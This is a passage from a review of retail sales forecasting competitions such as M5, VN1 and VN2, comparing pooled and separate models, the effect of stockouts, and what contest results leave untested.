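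Models fitted separately to each time series did poorly in the four later contests. In the Rossmann contest, the best simpler entry fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to each store and used one pooled model to predict their errors, but it finished 26th and the winner beat it by 11%. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute the success of machine learning in these contests to sales with many zeros and to useful outside information, such as promotions. The machine learning models differed from the separate models in much more than pooling, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of pooling alone.

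### Contests and retests since M5

The VN1 contest in 2024 used 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, a 2025 paper that uses these data, reports 46 retailers and 328 warehouses, so the series are much more varied than Walmart's. More than 250 individuals or teams forecast the next 13 weeks. According to the journal Foresight (2025), LightGBM and combinations of models again did well, but surprisingly few participants beat a forecast of no change. The score added the size of the average bias to the absolute error, so getting the overall level right mattered here too.

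Its successor, VN2, scored entrants on the cost of their weekly stock orders instead of on forecast errors. An unsold item cost 0.2 a week and a missed sale cost 1. The winner trained on all 599 series together, with a separate model for each of the next three weeks. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* explains that each series was scaled by its own size and that the model received store, product and series identifiers as inputs. The model could therefore learn patterns specific to one store, product or series while sharing everything else. The paper warns that such identifiers usually don't carry over to new products or stores, for which categories are a better input.

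In the VN2 data, stockouts would also distort forecasts that split a total among products by their recent shares of sales. Products were out of stock in 10.6% of the weekly records, and their recorded sales were then zero. A product that was unavailable for two of the last four weeks would get roughly half the share it should, and the shop would order too little of it again. The winner treated out-of-stock weeks as missing data.

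Some evidence from 2025 favors training models on separate groups over pooling. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) compared tree-based models and neural networks on sales data from physical shops and found that tree models trained on individual groups were consistently the most accurate and the most efficient to run. This contradicts the unit-level results of Ma and Fildes, though the two studies used different data. Groups may be more useful where they differ in ways that a pooled model can't learn from its inputs.

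Other recent work on the M5 data takes pooled models as its starting point and addresses different questions. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) trained ten pooled models on M5 and VN1 to test whether combining them is worth the computing time. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* examined how often such models need retraining.

### What contests leave untested

Contest entries differ in many ways at once, so the final scores aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributed. The M5 winner's method differed from the best benchmark in its type of model, use of prices and events, pooling, groups and averaging of six forecasts. Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods, and descriptions are also missing from Kaggle's earlier contests. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) therefore recommends that organisers try to find out why a method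 works and whether it would work elsewhere, instead of concentrating on picking a winner.

To test grouping, a researcher would have to keep the model and its inputs fixed and change only the groups. Ma and Fildes came close but didn't include random groups of the same sizes or clusters found by an algorithm. Random groups would be especially useful for the recursive models, whose forecasts of totals improved with smaller groups.

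Walmart is also an unusual retailer. Kolassa points out that it keeps prices steadily low and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with simple methods. Recent shares are probably also more reliable at Walmart than at a chain that rotates promotions among its products, where a product's share over the last four weeks may reflect a promotion that has just ended.

Even a reliable difference of 0.5% or 1% in unit-level accuracy may not change what a shop orders. Kolassa examined 929 products at a European retailer and found that only 168 could be ordered individually, while 381 came in packs of twelve. If the shelf is empty, forecasts of four and six items both lead to an order for one pack of twelve.
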